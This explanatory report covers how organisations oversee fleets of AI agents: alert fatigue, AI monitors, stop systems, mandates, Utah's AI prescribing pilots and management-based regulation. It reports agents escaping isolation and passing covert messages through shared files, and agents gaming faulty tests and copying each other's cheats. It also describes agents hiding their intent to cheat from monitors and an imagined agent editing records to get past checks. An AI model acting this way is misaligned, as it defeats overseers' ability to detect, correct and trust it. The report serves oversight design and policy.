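In the last row, the agents are ten times safer. The number of alerts hardly changes, but the manager now has to dismiss 111 false ones for every real one, and she will probably start dismissing them without looking. Passi and Singh similarly argue that a highly reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one, because users become complacent.

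### Long watches and repetitive reviews

People are bad at watching screens for long periods, so the manager would do poorly if she ignored the alerts and watched the screens herself. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth had volunteers watch a pointer step round a blank dial for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more of the jumps after the first half-hour, a decline psychologists call the vigilance decrement. It sets in when almost nothing happens, unlike approval fatigue. The manager's task is also harder than the volunteers', since a fraudulent payment may look exactly like a genuine one.

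She could instead review the agents' work afterwards, at her own pace. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, argue that this makes the work more eventful but also more repetitive. They followed eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months. Besides teaching, the tutors reviewed conversations between 159 students and an AI learning assistant, and gave feedback on at least five a week.

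The tutors found the workload manageable but called the task boring, tedious and "like a chore", and one called it "time-consuming for the wrong reasons". Their main complaint was that they couldn't tell whether their feedback changed anything.

In the ninth week the researchers changed the interface in six ways. Tutors could filter conversations, save them for later, share them with other tutors, message students, and receive comments on their own feedback. The researchers also used the tutors' feedback to revise the assistant's instructions, so that tutors could see some effect. Filtering and sharing were the most popular features. Tutors still doubted the impact of their feedback, because the assistant changed only once.

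The tutors also disagreed about how the assistant should behave, a problem that had little to do with the interface. One tutor noticed a fault in one conversation and the opposite fault in the next. Faas and colleagues conclude that the organisation has to set the standard for the assistant's behaviour. An accounts manager would have the same difficulty if nobody had told her whether paying an invoice three days early counts as an error.

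The study measured how the tutors experienced the work, not how many of the assistant's mistakes they caught, and they used the new interface for only about three weeks. Tutors liked the filter because it let them pick the most stimulating conversations, but in an accounts office, choosing items that way could lead staff to overlook dangerous payments, which may be among the dullest.

### Understanding an alert

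Passi and Singh divide effective oversight into four components: knowledge of what the system can and cannot do, observation of its actions, control over how it works, and timely intervention when it fails. Intervention depends on the other three, since someone who can't tell when the system is failing won't know when to pause it.

The fieldwork took place in a computational biology laboratory, where a team was testing whether agents could do ordinary research tasks. In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The accepted method is to average the speeds for each fly, then average across the group. The agent instead used a single fly to represent the whole group. By chance, that fly's speeds were close to the group's average, so the answer fell within the permitted range and passed. The team discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed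 how the agent had reached its answer.

A monitor that checks only results would have missed this too. In the accounts office, an agent might compare an invoice with the wrong purchase order and still pay the right amount to the right supplier. That payment does no harm, but the agent will make the same mistake on an invoice where it causes a wrong payment.

The laboratory also had a quick way to spot some errors. A fly's left and right legs alternate when it walks, so the lead researcher looked at a plot of both legs before trusting an agent's analysis of their movement. If the lines did not alternate, something had gone wrong earlier. Passi and Singh recommend designing monitoring around cues like this instead of showing people everything. But the plot could still look plausible if every label were off by one frame, which might happen if an agent moved data between two programming languages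 that number video frames differently.

A chart of daily payments per supplier might help the accounts manager in the same way. It would show if the fleet had paid a supplier twice, but not if a supplier's account number had changed.

The laboratory team examined the agents' work after each run and did not watch them continuously. The fieldwork is therefore good evidence that people struggle to reconstruct what an agent did, but weaker evidence for the report's claim that live monitoring is even harder. That claim still seems likely, because the overseer has to interpret the same material while the agent keeps acting.

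### Why watching each agent is not enough

Some failures cannot be detected by looking at any single action. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company paused internal access to a model built for long tasks after it failed in ways that earlier tests had not captured. OpenAI then began monitoring the model's whole trajectory, the sequence of actions it takes during a task.

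Other failures involve several agents. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated environment and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. The Japanese news article *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (日本時事新聞, 2026) reports that agents that should have had no contact with one another wrote files to an internal software library and used it as a message board. Someone monitoring only one of the agents might have seen just a program saving a file.

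Agents can also learn bad habits from one another. Suppose the accounts software rejects any invoice that doesn't match its purchase order, and one agent gets round this by editing the purchase order. The manager notices, reverses the change and marks it "rejected" in a log that all forty agents can read. She has corrected one agent, but the other 39 can now learn the workaround from the log.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested something very similar in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem and a set of tests, one of which expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. Vaid instructed the agents not to write code just to pass the faulty test, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task.

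When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could open a shared file of their teammates' earlier code, with each entry marked as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat there, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Catching a cheat did not reliably stop agents that saw it from cheating too. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents (34%) that then saw the cheat in the file went on to cheat. Vaid concludes that rejection offers little protection, which is slightly too strong because agents copied accepted cheats far more often than rejected ones. Still, a company whose reviewer catches almost everything would not expect a third of the agents that see a violation to repeat it.

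Vaid offers two explanations for the copying, and both are probably right. Agents treat an "accepted" label as permission, which is why they copied less when the label changed. The code also gives them a working method, whatever its label.

Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours and one planted agent cheated in every round. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Warnings helped if they came early. After an honest agent warned the team about a cheat, 20% of agents still cheated if the cheat had no label, but 82% did if the file had already marked it as accepted.

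Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, and the results varied between models. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. The task was also unusual because an honest agent could not pass it. Most invoices match their purchase orders, so agents that pay them have less reason to cheat.

The accounts manager should treat the shared log as part of the incident, find out which agents could read the entry, and move it somewhere they can't. Vaid did not test whether removing a rejected cheat stops the spread. Some evidence supports restarting the agents. After seeing an accepted cheat, 70% of agents cheated on a new problem in the same conversation. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%, compared with 32% for agents who had seen no cheat.

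### AI monitors

Another AI can read the logs when there are too many for people to read. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes four automated layers that come before any human response. First, probes look for warning signs in a model's internal activity. A second model then reviews the behaviour, an agent investigates, and a further automated investigation follows. SecurityWeek reported OpenAI's estimate that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors.

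Adding layers of monitoring reduces the number of false alerts that reach a person. Suppose a second AI re-examines the accounts office's 65 hourly alerts, keeps 90% of the real ones and dismisses 90% of the false ones. The manager now gets about 11 alerts an hour, nearly half of them real, and at three minutes each she can review them in 33 minutes. But the two layers together catch 81% of harmful actions, down from 90% with the first layer alone, and later layers can't catch an action that the first one failed to flag.

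The obvious objection is that someone now has to oversee the monitor, and can't read everything it read. According to IT Brief UK, OpenAI acknowledged that it could not yet confidently measure how often its monitor misses misbehaviour in open-ended real use.

Overseeing a monitor can still be easier than overseeing the agents directly, because the manager has one monitor to evaluate instead of forty agents, and its job is narrow enough to test with known cases. AI monitors have also done well at detection. Vaid's reviewer, which was the same model as the agents it reviewed, rejected 171 of 172 cheats. Anthropic's classifier blocked far more of the dangerous commands in its trial than the human testers did.

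The objection is strongest where the monitor and the agents share a weakness. If both run on the same model, a forged supplier email that fools one may well fool the other. Neither test measured this, because the monitors could recognise the kinds of cheats and commands used. OpenAI's replay of earlier incidents has a related limitation. OpenAI found that its new safeguards caught considerably more of the model's unwanted actions and missed only low-severity ones, but it had built them in response to the same model's failures.

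Agents can also learn to hide things from a monitor. Many monitors read an agent's written reasoning, where agents sometimes state an intention to cheat. Vaid cites research in which developers rewarded agents during training for satisfying such a monitor. Under strong pressure, the agents kept cheating but stopped writing down their intention. Passi and Singh add that the explanations agents give for their work are often incomplete or wrong. A monitor should therefore treat an admission as strong evidence of misconduct, but an innocent explanation as only weak evidence of good conduct. The company should also avoid training its agents to satisfy the monitor.

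### How fast a fleet can stop

EU law requires that overseers of high-risk AI systems be able to stop them safely, but stopping forty agents takes more than a button. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes one of the most developed stop functions, a central system that halts a research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

*OpenAI部署AI“控制室”* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, explains how Control Room works. A research job needs authorisation each time it requests output from a model. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends its identification number to Control Room, and the job's next request fails. Stopping a job can take up to 35 seconds because the system temporarily stores earlier authorisations. If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, all requests fail until it is working again.

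This design has two advantages over a stop button in each agent's program. It works even if the programmer forgot to include a stop button, and a fault in the stop system halts the agents instead of leaving them unsupervised. Halting on a fault suits research, but it would be dangerous for agents controlling a moving vehicle, where stopping safely may take several further actions.

The 35 seconds begin only once a person or an automated monitor has decided to stop the job, and the earlier steps can take much longer. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in training found a gap in its isolation and sent questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the job stopped only after two and a half hours.

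At the accounts fleet's pace, agents take about 12 consequential actions in 35 seconds and 3,000 in two and a half hours. Most of the delay in September probably went on working out what had happened, so a faster halt would probably have made little difference.

OpenAI already had a rule meant to prevent such delays. In August, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* tightened the company's monitoring standards. SecurityWeek reported that the new standards require responders to a high-priority alert to pause the activity unless they can conclusively prove within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If the September alert counted as high priority, the job ran for about two hours longer than the rule allowed.

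The rule is a good one for other organisations to copy, because uncertainty leads to a pause instead of more activity. It would be better still if the pause happened automatically when time ran out. OpenAI does stop jobs automatically when its monitoring detects that a research model has reached the internet, which takes little interpretation.

The accounts office could not halt the whole fleet at every alert, because it would do so 65 times an hour. It also needs smaller stops. It could hold an unusual payment while the other agents carry on. It could stop an agent that has edited a purchase order, along with any others that read about the edit. Halting all forty agents would make sense if several began changing bank details at once, or if the monitor itself failed. Passi and Singh recommend deciding in advance who may halt agents, revoke their access to other systems and order them to redo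 work. Otherwise the manager may spend the first half-hour looking for someone with authority to stop the fleet.

Stopping an agent also doesn't reverse what it has done. OpenAI's developer guide *Misalignment monitoring* warns that an action may be complete before the monitor identifies a concern, and advises developers to review any changes the agent has made. If the manager halts the fleet at 3:50 p.m., the payments that agents scheduled that morning will still go out at 4:00 unless the stop function also holds the payment run. She then has to find out which invoices the agents had entered but not paid, or paid but not recorded, before she can safely restart the agents.

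## Setting the limits within which a fleet may act

By the time the manager halts the fleet at 3:50 p.m., the finance director, who is in command in the accounts office, should already have decided who may halt it and whether a halt also holds the four o'clock payments. In practice, being in command means making such decisions before the agents run, writing them down and reviewing them regularly.

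Organisations often set these limits late. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* cites an interviewee from a national government ministry who said that 94% of its staff used generative AI every day while the ministry was still writing its policies.

### Decisions to make before the agents start

The director first has to choose which tasks to delegate. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes how Dayos, an automation company, did this for its own IT support. Dayos scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent handles 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem and an engineer approves the fix. The agent doesn't handle the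 remaining 10%, which includes security changes.

The next decision is what data and tools each agent gets. IMDA recommends giving an agent only what its task requires, with software enforcing the limit where possible. Giving an agent read-only access to purchase orders is a stronger control than telling it not to edit them.

Spending caps need some arithmetic. If the average invoice is €400, the fleet pays 3,200 invoices in an eight-hour day, or €1.28 million. A daily cap of €1.5 million would stop agents that had started paying everything twice, but not an €18,000 payment to a fraudster. A second, narrower cap could limit payments to recently changed bank accounts. It should apply to the total, because a limit on single payments fails if someone splits the €18,000 into four payments. Caps per agent are also looser than they sound, because forty agents capped at €50,000 each can spend €2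 million.

The limits are even looser if agents can create more agents. IMDA notes that current identity systems do not work well when agents start sub-agents. It recommends giving each agent its own identity, tied to a responsible person or department, and recording every agent in a central register. Permissions should expire, agents should not be able to pass them on, and nobody should be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves.

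Finally, the director decides who can withdraw the system and what triggers a review. A mandate for the forty agents could fit on one page. The figures here are illustrative.

| Subject | Rule |
|---|---|
| Owner | The finance director. The accounts manager runs the fleet from day to day. |
| Permitted work | Match invoices, enter them in the ledger, schedule payments, and email suppliers about paperwork and payment dates. |
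| Prohibited work | Edit purchase orders, delete records, or change any agent's permissions. |
| Data and tools | Invoice mailbox, purchase orders (read-only), supplier records, ledger and payment scheduler. No payroll data or web browsing. |
| Manager's approval | Changes of bank details, first payments to new suppliers, and files leaving the company. Without an answer, the action does not go ahead. |
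| Spending | €1.5 million a day for the fleet, including at most €50,000 to bank accounts added or changed in the past 30 days. |
| Volume | 450 invoices an hour. If eight approvals are waiting, agents set aside any invoice that needs another. |
| Further agents | The orchestrator may replace a failed agent, but never run more than forty. No other agent may start one. |
| Stopping | The manager, her deputy or the director may halt the fleet at once. A halt also holds the next payment run. The director or a named substitute approves the restart. |
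| Review within two days | A payment to the wrong account, a cap reached, or eight approvals waiting on three days in a month. |
| Review before use | Any new model, tool or task. |
| Expiry | Six months after signature. If the director does not renew the mandate, the agents stop. |

The payment system should enforce the caps, because an agent that misreads an invoice may also misread its own limits. The rule on waiting approvals keeps the manager from having to rush, since eight approvals at five minutes each take forty minutes.

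### What developers and deployers each have to do

A company that buys its agents can enforce a mandate like this only if the developer has built the controls. A scientific meeting on AI safety in Singapore in May 2026 led to a consensus on research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. According to a companion report on agents, people can't approve every action in a long chain and should instead decide at set points, using a mix of prior approval, live monitoring, batch review and AI-assisted review.

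Under the consensus, developers should build ways for an agent to pause and ask for input, and a stop mechanism that the agent cannot tamper with. Deployers should choose which kinds of oversight suit each task and when to intervene. Whoever operates the orchestrator should oversee all the agents it directs, and whoever controls the systems those agents act on should be able to reverse the effects. In the accounts office, the orchestrator and the systems could be run by two different companies, so the contract needs to name them.

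IMDA addresses organisations that deploy agents, whether they build or buy them. Leaders should set the permitted uses and limits, product teams should test and monitor the agents, and security teams should try to break them. IMDA also wants organisations to audit their overseers by tracking how often the overseers reject or change an action and how long they take. A very low rejection rate may mean that someone is approving actions without reviewing them.

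Singapore's framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*.

Deployers should adjust IMDA's examples before applying them. IMDA lists sending communications and making payments among the irreversible actions that might need approval. Applied literally, that would give the accounts office 800 approvals an hour, enough to keep more than 13 people busy without a break at one minute each. Elsewhere, IMDA mentions payments "above a predefined amount", which is more workable, but the director still has to choose the amount.

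### Loosening checks as a record grows

Graduated autonomy means starting with strict checks and relaxing them as the agents prove reliable. The Singapore consensus supports this approach on the principle that agents should earn more autonomy through demonstrated performance.

Suppose the director wants agents to handle first payments to new suppliers when the invoice is under €500. At first the manager approves each payment. Later the agents pay, and she reviews every payment the same day. Eventually she checks only a sample.

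Each step adds a different risk. Once review comes after payment, some mistakes take effect outside the company before anyone sees them, so the director needs evidence that the company can correct them in time. Once the manager checks only a sample, nobody sees most of the mistakes. The director then needs evidence that mistakes are rare, and some other way of hearing about them, such as supplier complaints.

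*Generative AI for trustworthy systems* proposes that organisations should match the authority they give AI to their ability to test, contain and oversee it. Giving AI more authority than that creates risk, and giving it less creates needless friction. This hypothesis comes from 18 interviews and nobody has yet tested it quantitatively, but it gives the director a good reason to leave some tasks at the first stage permanently.

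### Utah's acne prescriptions

In October 2026, Utah began a pilot of graduated autonomy in which an AI from Nolla Health issues new prescriptions for acne from a short list of topical treatments. Bruce (2026) reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* that physicians' checks loosen in three stages.

| Patients | Physician's check | If there are no serious errors so far, the true rate is probably below |
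|---|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves every prescription before it goes out | 3% |
| Up to the 500th | Reviews every decision afterwards | 0.6% |
| After the 500th | Checks a weekly sample | Depends on the size of the sample |

The last column comes from a standard calculation. If the AI made a serious error in 3% of cases, it would have about a 5% chance of getting through 100 patients without one. A first stage with no serious errors therefore makes rates above 3% unlikely, but a rate of 2% is still quite plausible.

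At a 2% rate, the AI would make about eight serious errors among the next 400 patients. Without advance approval of prescriptions, this could be acceptable for a skin cream if a physician reviews each case within a day or so and can reach the patient, but not for a drug that can do serious harm with the first dose. The first step, replacing advance approval with later review, therefore requires both a clean record and proof that the review is fast enough.

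Setting the number of patients in each stage also doesn't establish how well the AI must perform to pass it. In a separate pilot, a company called Legion uses AI to renew prescriptions. The Utah Department of Commerce requires that physicians agree with that AI in more than 98% of the first 250 cases and more than 99% of the next 1,000, which allows at most four disagreements in the first stage and nine in the second. Nolla's stages are much shorter, even though its AI makes a first prescribing decision, which is arguably harder than a renewal. The milder risks of topical treatments may justify some of that difference.

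Agreement rates also don't distinguish minor disagreements from dangerous ones. Four disagreements could be about which of two similar creams to use, or about a drug that is unsafe in pregnancy. In a third pilot, run by Doctronic, reviewers score each disagreement for risk, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026). Seeing the AI's decision first may also influence physicians, so in some cases they should record their own before they see it.

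The state should wait for follow-up results, as well as counting patients, before the move to a weekly sample. Acne treatments take weeks to work, so a busy service could reach its 500th patient before the first ones know whether their treatment helped.

The size of the sample matters as much as the record behind it. Suppose the AI writes 1,000 prescriptions a week, five of them seriously wrong, and a physician checks 20. The physician would find one error every ten weeks on average, and in that time 50 patients would have received a wrong prescription. In the Doctronic pilot, the sample is about 10% of prescriptions, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. With a sample that size, the physician in this example would find an error every two weeks on average.

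Tightening the checks again should take much less evidence than loosening them. One serious error that the AI could easily repeat, a cluster of skin reactions, or a fall in agreement below the pass mark should bring back prior approval for similar cases until someone has explained the problem. A new model or an addition to the list of treatments should restart the count. If the physician misses a weekly sample, the AI should stop prescribing until someone has checked it. Nolla charges patients from $4.99 a month, which leaves little money for physicians' time, so the company shouldn't be the only one deciding whether any of these things has happened.

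Utah's contract with Nolla has several features of a good mandate. The *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), which also includes the state's licensing division as a party, runs for twelve months and covers only the services in Nolla's proposal. Every party must sign any amendment to that proposal. Nolla may not use its terms of service to disclaim liability for harm its AI causes.

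It is less clear whom the state consults. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in April that it had learned of the Doctronic agreement only after it was made. Physicians are well placed to say which errors should end a pilot, and their advice is most useful before it starts.

### How mandates fail

The simplest failure is that nobody revisits the limits. IMDA reports that in Tencent's coding agent, permission to edit files lasts for one session, while permission to run a shell command is permanent for that project or command. A permanent permission reduces interruptions, but it stays in force after the project has changed and the person who granted it has left. Tencent partly compensates by asking again when a command looks suspicious. An expiry date is more reliable, because the permission lapses even if everyone forgets about it.

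The record may also consist mostly of easy cases. If 1% of invoices come from new suppliers, 500 correct payments include only about five to new suppliers, which is almost no evidence of how the agents handle them. Doctronic's pilot addresses this by requiring physicians to review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug. But even within a class, most of the record could come from stable patients. Researchers at Emory University were concerned about drugs that need frequent dose changes and patients whose condition changes quickly, according to Winship Cancer Institute's *Researchers explore legal and ethical questions raised by Utah AI prescription pilot*. The director should count cases separately for each kind of decision and seek out difficult cases.

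A record can also go out of date suddenly, because an agent's behaviour depends on its model, instructions, tools and stored memory, and a vendor may change the model without the customer doing anything. IMDA recommends defining in advance which changes trigger a review, because changing one agent can affect others connected to it. After an update, the accounts office could test the new version on several hundred old invoices, including known frauds, and then return to stricter checks for a few weeks. Making the fleet build its full record again after every minor update would be safer still, but with monthly updates it might never leave the first stage. Agents that learn from experience are harder to manage, since they can change without any update to trigger the review.

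The most serious failure is a commander who depends too heavily on the system to stop it. Dayos retired its old IT support software within 45 days and saved $121,000 a year in licences, but a company that gives up its old system has less to fall back on. If an accounts office has dismissed its clerks, the finance director may have the authority to withdraw the agents but never use it, because the clerks are no longer there to take over the work.

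Most invoices can wait. Five clerks who each process four invoices an hour could handle 5% of the usual volume, perhaps enough for the urgent ones. After a one-day halt, a fleet running 10% above its normal rate would clear the backlog in ten working days. The director can test this by halting the fleet for a day each quarter and having the clerks pay the urgent invoices by hand.

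## Writing a duty for the whole system: management-based regulation

No law requires the finance director to write a mandate for the forty agents in the accounts office. Article 14 of the AI Act doesn't cover them, because paying suppliers is not one of the Act's high-risk purposes. To make every company with such a fleet keep it under control, a lawmaker could require a particular safeguard, result, or way of managing the risk.

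### Equipment, results and plans

Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, analysed this choice and named the last option. In a restaurant kitchen, a technology-based rule might require a certain type of refrigerator. A performance-based rule might set a maximum level of bacteria in the food and let the cook decide how to stay below it. Under management-based regulation, the restaurant would have to work out for itself where food could become contaminated, plan how to prevent that, and follow the plan.

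Requiring specific equipment works when companies are similar enough for one method to suit them all. Requiring a specific result works when the regulator can measure it at a reasonable cost. Coglianese and Lazer recommend management-based regulation where companies differ widely and nobody can cheaply measure the harm they cause.

Management-based regulation complicates the relationship between government and business. Regulators have to step in at several stages instead of checking one machine or one number, and people can disagree about what counts as good management. In a 2001 working paper, Coglianese and Lazer described the approach as moving discretion from the regulator to the company.

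Agent fleets pay invoices, screen job applicants and write software, and whether a regulator can measure the harm they cause depends on the task. A supplier who hasn't been paid will complain, so most misdirected payments come to light. An applicant whom the supermarket chain's agents wrongly rejected gets the same email as every other rejected applicant and may never find out. The case for management-based regulation is therefore stronger for hiring than for payments.

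### The same duty written four ways

Suppose a lawmaker wants to stop agents from sending money to the wrong account. The table shows four versions of the duty, including one that requires approval of every action.

| Type of rule | The duty | What an inspector could check | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | Payment software must hold any payment to a changed bank account for 48 hours. | Whether the hold works, with one test payment | A fraudster poses as a new supplier, so no account changes. |
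| Performance | No more than one payment in 100,000 may go to the wrong account in any quarter. | The number of wrong payments, if the company finds and reports them | The money has gone before anyone counts it. |
| Management | The company must identify how its agents could misdirect money, adopt and test controls, keep records, and correct whatever fails. | Whether the plan fits the fleet and staff follow it | The company writes a plan and ignores it. |
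| Approval | An employee must approve every consequential action before it takes effect. | The approval log and the number of reviewers | Reviewers approve without reading. |

Luck greatly affects who passes the performance rule, even though it looks like the most objective of the rules. The accounts fleet makes about 200,000 payments a quarter, so the limit allows two mistakes. If the agents' true error rate were twice the limit, the company would still pass about 24% of the time, and if it were half the limit, the company would fail about 8% of the time. A small company that makes 2,000 payments a quarter could run dangerous agents for years before it counted a single mistake.

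The approval rule produces the tidiest evidence, a log of who approved each action, but an inspector would learn more from how many reviewers the company employs. Reviewing all 1,200 hourly actions for one minute each would take 20 people working without a break, or 29 at the 70% limit, so a company that employs two reviewers cannot be doing it. Even full staffing would not prove that the reviewers catch much, since the testers in Anthropic's trial rejected so few of the planted commands.

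The technology rule is the best of the four for a danger everyone already understands. An inspector can check compliance in minutes, and the company can't argue about what the rule means. But it doesn't cover dangers the lawmaker didn't foresee, and agents will bring many of them. A sensible law would combine a management duty for the whole fleet with a few fixed technology rules.

### Leashes and guardrails

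In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) make the general case for applying management-based regulation to AI. They argue that AI has too many uses, and changes too fast, for a regulator to know where to put the fixed limits, or "guardrails", that politicians often call for. For example, a ban on using race as a variable would not end discrimination, because a model can still discriminate by using postcodes that correlate with race. The ban could even make the discrimination harder for developers to find and correct.

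Some proponents of management-based regulation compare it to a leash, which lets a dog explore but protects other people only while somebody holds the other end. A company would have to document what its AI is for, look for ways it could fail, act on what it finds, and keep repeating these steps.

Coglianese and Crum cite the death of a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. A self-driving test car detected the woman 5.6 seconds before hitting her but couldn't determine what she was. The person in the driver's seat, whose job was to take over if the system failed, was allegedly watching television on her phone. Coglianese and Crum suggest that an outside reviewer of the company's safety plan might have asked for more testing at night. The reviewer would have had far more time to consider the danger than the car or its driver did, though nobody can know whether more testing would have prevented the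 crash.

How demanding the duty should be depends on the possible harm and the system's record. As a starting point, Coglianese and Crum ask whether the law would regulate a person doing the same task and, if not, whether using AI adds a new risk. Few countries regulate how a clerk pays invoices, but forty agents that share a model create a new risk because they can repeat one mistake 400 times an hour.

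The leash metaphor fits a fleet less well, since one person would oversee forty agents. Coglianese and Crum mostly have in mind managers and engineers who supervise how a company develops and uses AI, and they don't discuss how many systems one person can handle. A duty for fleets should require the company to calculate how many agents one person can oversee and show how it reached that number.

### The parts of the duty

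The table sets out seven parts of a management-based duty. The last column gives the nearest provisions of the AI Act, which would apply only if the system were high-risk.

| Part | In the accounts office | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis | A list of ways the fleet could misdirect money, including failures between agents | Article 9 |
| Controls | Payment holds, spending caps, approvals and a way to stop the fleet | Article 9 |
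| Records | Logs of the agents' actions, and every version of the plan | Articles 11 and 12 |
| Internal review | A check by someone outside the accounts team, twice a year and after any new model or tool | Article 17 |
| Outside audit | An independent test of whether the controls work | Article 43, for a few systems |
| Incident reports | Notice to the regulator of serious losses and near misses | Articles 72 and 73 |
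| Penalties | Fines for having no plan, ignoring it or hiding an incident | Article 99 |

A useful hazard analysis is specific. An entry that says only "fraud" is too vague to act on. A better entry would say that a forged email could lead an agent to change a supplier's bank details, that the manager's phone call to the supplier is meant to catch this, and that the call fails if she uses the phone number in the email. It would also name the person responsible for the control and the date someone last tested it.

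Incident reports keep the analysis up to date, as long as people are willing to make them. Coglianese and Crum point to the US Federal Aviation Administration's anonymous system for reporting dangerous behaviour by pilots. Penalties should also encourage reporting. A company that expects a fine for every wrong payment has a reason not to report its mistakes, so the heaviest fines should be for concealment and for abandoning the plan.

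The AI Act already contains much of this. Article 9 requires the provider to manage risk in a "continuous iterative process" throughout the system's life. It must identify and evaluate foreseeable risks, including those from misuse, add any that emerge after sale, and take measures against them. It must also consider how much knowledge and training it can expect the deployer to have.

Article 17 requires the provider to have a quality management system that includes written procedures for design, testing, data and incident reporting, and a record of who is responsible for what. Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on how the system performs in use. Where relevant, the provider must also analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems, which is the closest these provisions come to covering fleets. Article 73 generally gives the provider 15 days to report a serious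 incident, and less time for the worst ones.

One gap that matters for fleets is that providers of most Annex III systems, including recruitment software, assess their own compliance before sale, so no outsider has to examine the plan at that stage. For the most dangerous systems, lawmakers could instead require official approval before use, as the US Department of Defense does for some autonomous weapons.

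The other gap is that the Act places most of the planning on the provider, although the deployer decides how many agents to run and how many people to employ. The supermarket chain can put forty screening agents under one supervisor without writing its own hazard analysis under Article 9. A duty for fleets should require a plan from the deployer too.

### Chemical plants, juice and chicken

Nobody has yet measured how such a duty affects agent fleets, and the AI Act's high-risk rules don't apply until December 2027. The evidence comes from older industries and is limited. In 2006, Coglianese and Nash noted in *Management-Based Strategies* that there were still relatively few empirical studies.

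The best-known study of management-based regulation is *Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007). In the 1990s, 14 US states had laws that made factories review how they used toxic chemicals and set goals and procedures for reducing the risk. Massachusetts, for example, required a plan but did not oblige the factory to carry it out. Bennear compared changes at about 31,000 factories in states with and without such laws. The laws cut toxic releases by roughly 30%, a large effect for a duty to plan, but the effect was no longer detectable after about six years.

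Factories may have made the cheap improvements first, then run out. An agent fleet changes faster than a chemical plant, and each new model brings new dangers and probably new cheap fixes. That could make the benefits last longer, but only if the company repeats its analysis after each change.

A related study, *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, also used differences in when states acted. It found strong evidence that pollution-prevention programmes can affect toxic releases. But both studies relied on figures the factories reported themselves. Another version of the paper warns that closer monitoring can raise or lower reported releases, depending on how well regulators can verify them. The same problem would arise with agents. A company that starts looking properly for misdirected payments will report more of them, and a regulator who treated the rise as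 a failure would be punishing the company for improving its checks.

Planning has worked less well without outside checks. After the Bhopal disaster of 1984, the US chemical industry's trade association started Responsible Care, which committed members to a set of management practices. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, found that members improved their environmental performance more slowly than non-members. At the time, the association did not require outside audits or punish members that ignored the practices.

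Food companies use a method called hazard analysis and critical control points (HACCP). A juice maker, for instance, identifies the steps at which germs could get in or survive, sets a limit at each one, such as a minimum temperature, and records whether it met the limit. Coglianese and Crum cite an evaluation by Minor and Parrett that found fewer foodborne illnesses after the United States required such plans for juice. But the plans may not explain the whole decline, because the rule also required a specific result, that processors kill 99.999% of the most relevant germs.

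A 1996 rule required American chicken plants to have HACCP plans and also set maximum rates of salmonella. Before the rule, about 20% of chickens had tested positive. In the US Department of Agriculture's tests, the rate had fallen to 11.5% in 2002 but rose to 16.3% in 2005, and the department responded by testing more at plants with poor results. Inspectors did not pick plants at random, so these figures are only a rough guide to the trend.

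The record gives drafters reasonable grounds to require plans, but little support for relying on them alone. The programme with no audits or sanctions did worst, and gains elsewhere faded even though the plans remained compulsory.

### What financial regulators are saying

Banks already work under rules of this type, and their regulators are considering whether those rules can cover AI agents. In May 2026, executives of the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board (FSB) suggested that retaining overall accountability matters more than keeping a human in the loop, as Alexander reported in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (2026).

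Some of the firms they regulate had already made a similar argument. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) covers three meetings with banks and insurers in late 2025. Several participants doubted that firms could keep validating models by tracing how inputs lead to outputs. They also noted that agents challenge the idea of a human in the loop. Several wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limits on outcomes.

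Shaping Tomorrow's *After Human-in-the-Loop* (2026) presents all this as regulators conceding that human oversight cannot keep up with agents. That goes too far. The strongest remarks at the roundtables came from firms, which would save money if regulators stopped expecting individual review. Shaping Tomorrow also notes that one US bank regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, still wants human oversight "embedded in workflows". In October, speakers at a Bloomberg event were still stressing the importance of a human in the loop, according to Bowie (2026), in *AI assistants for human overseers?*

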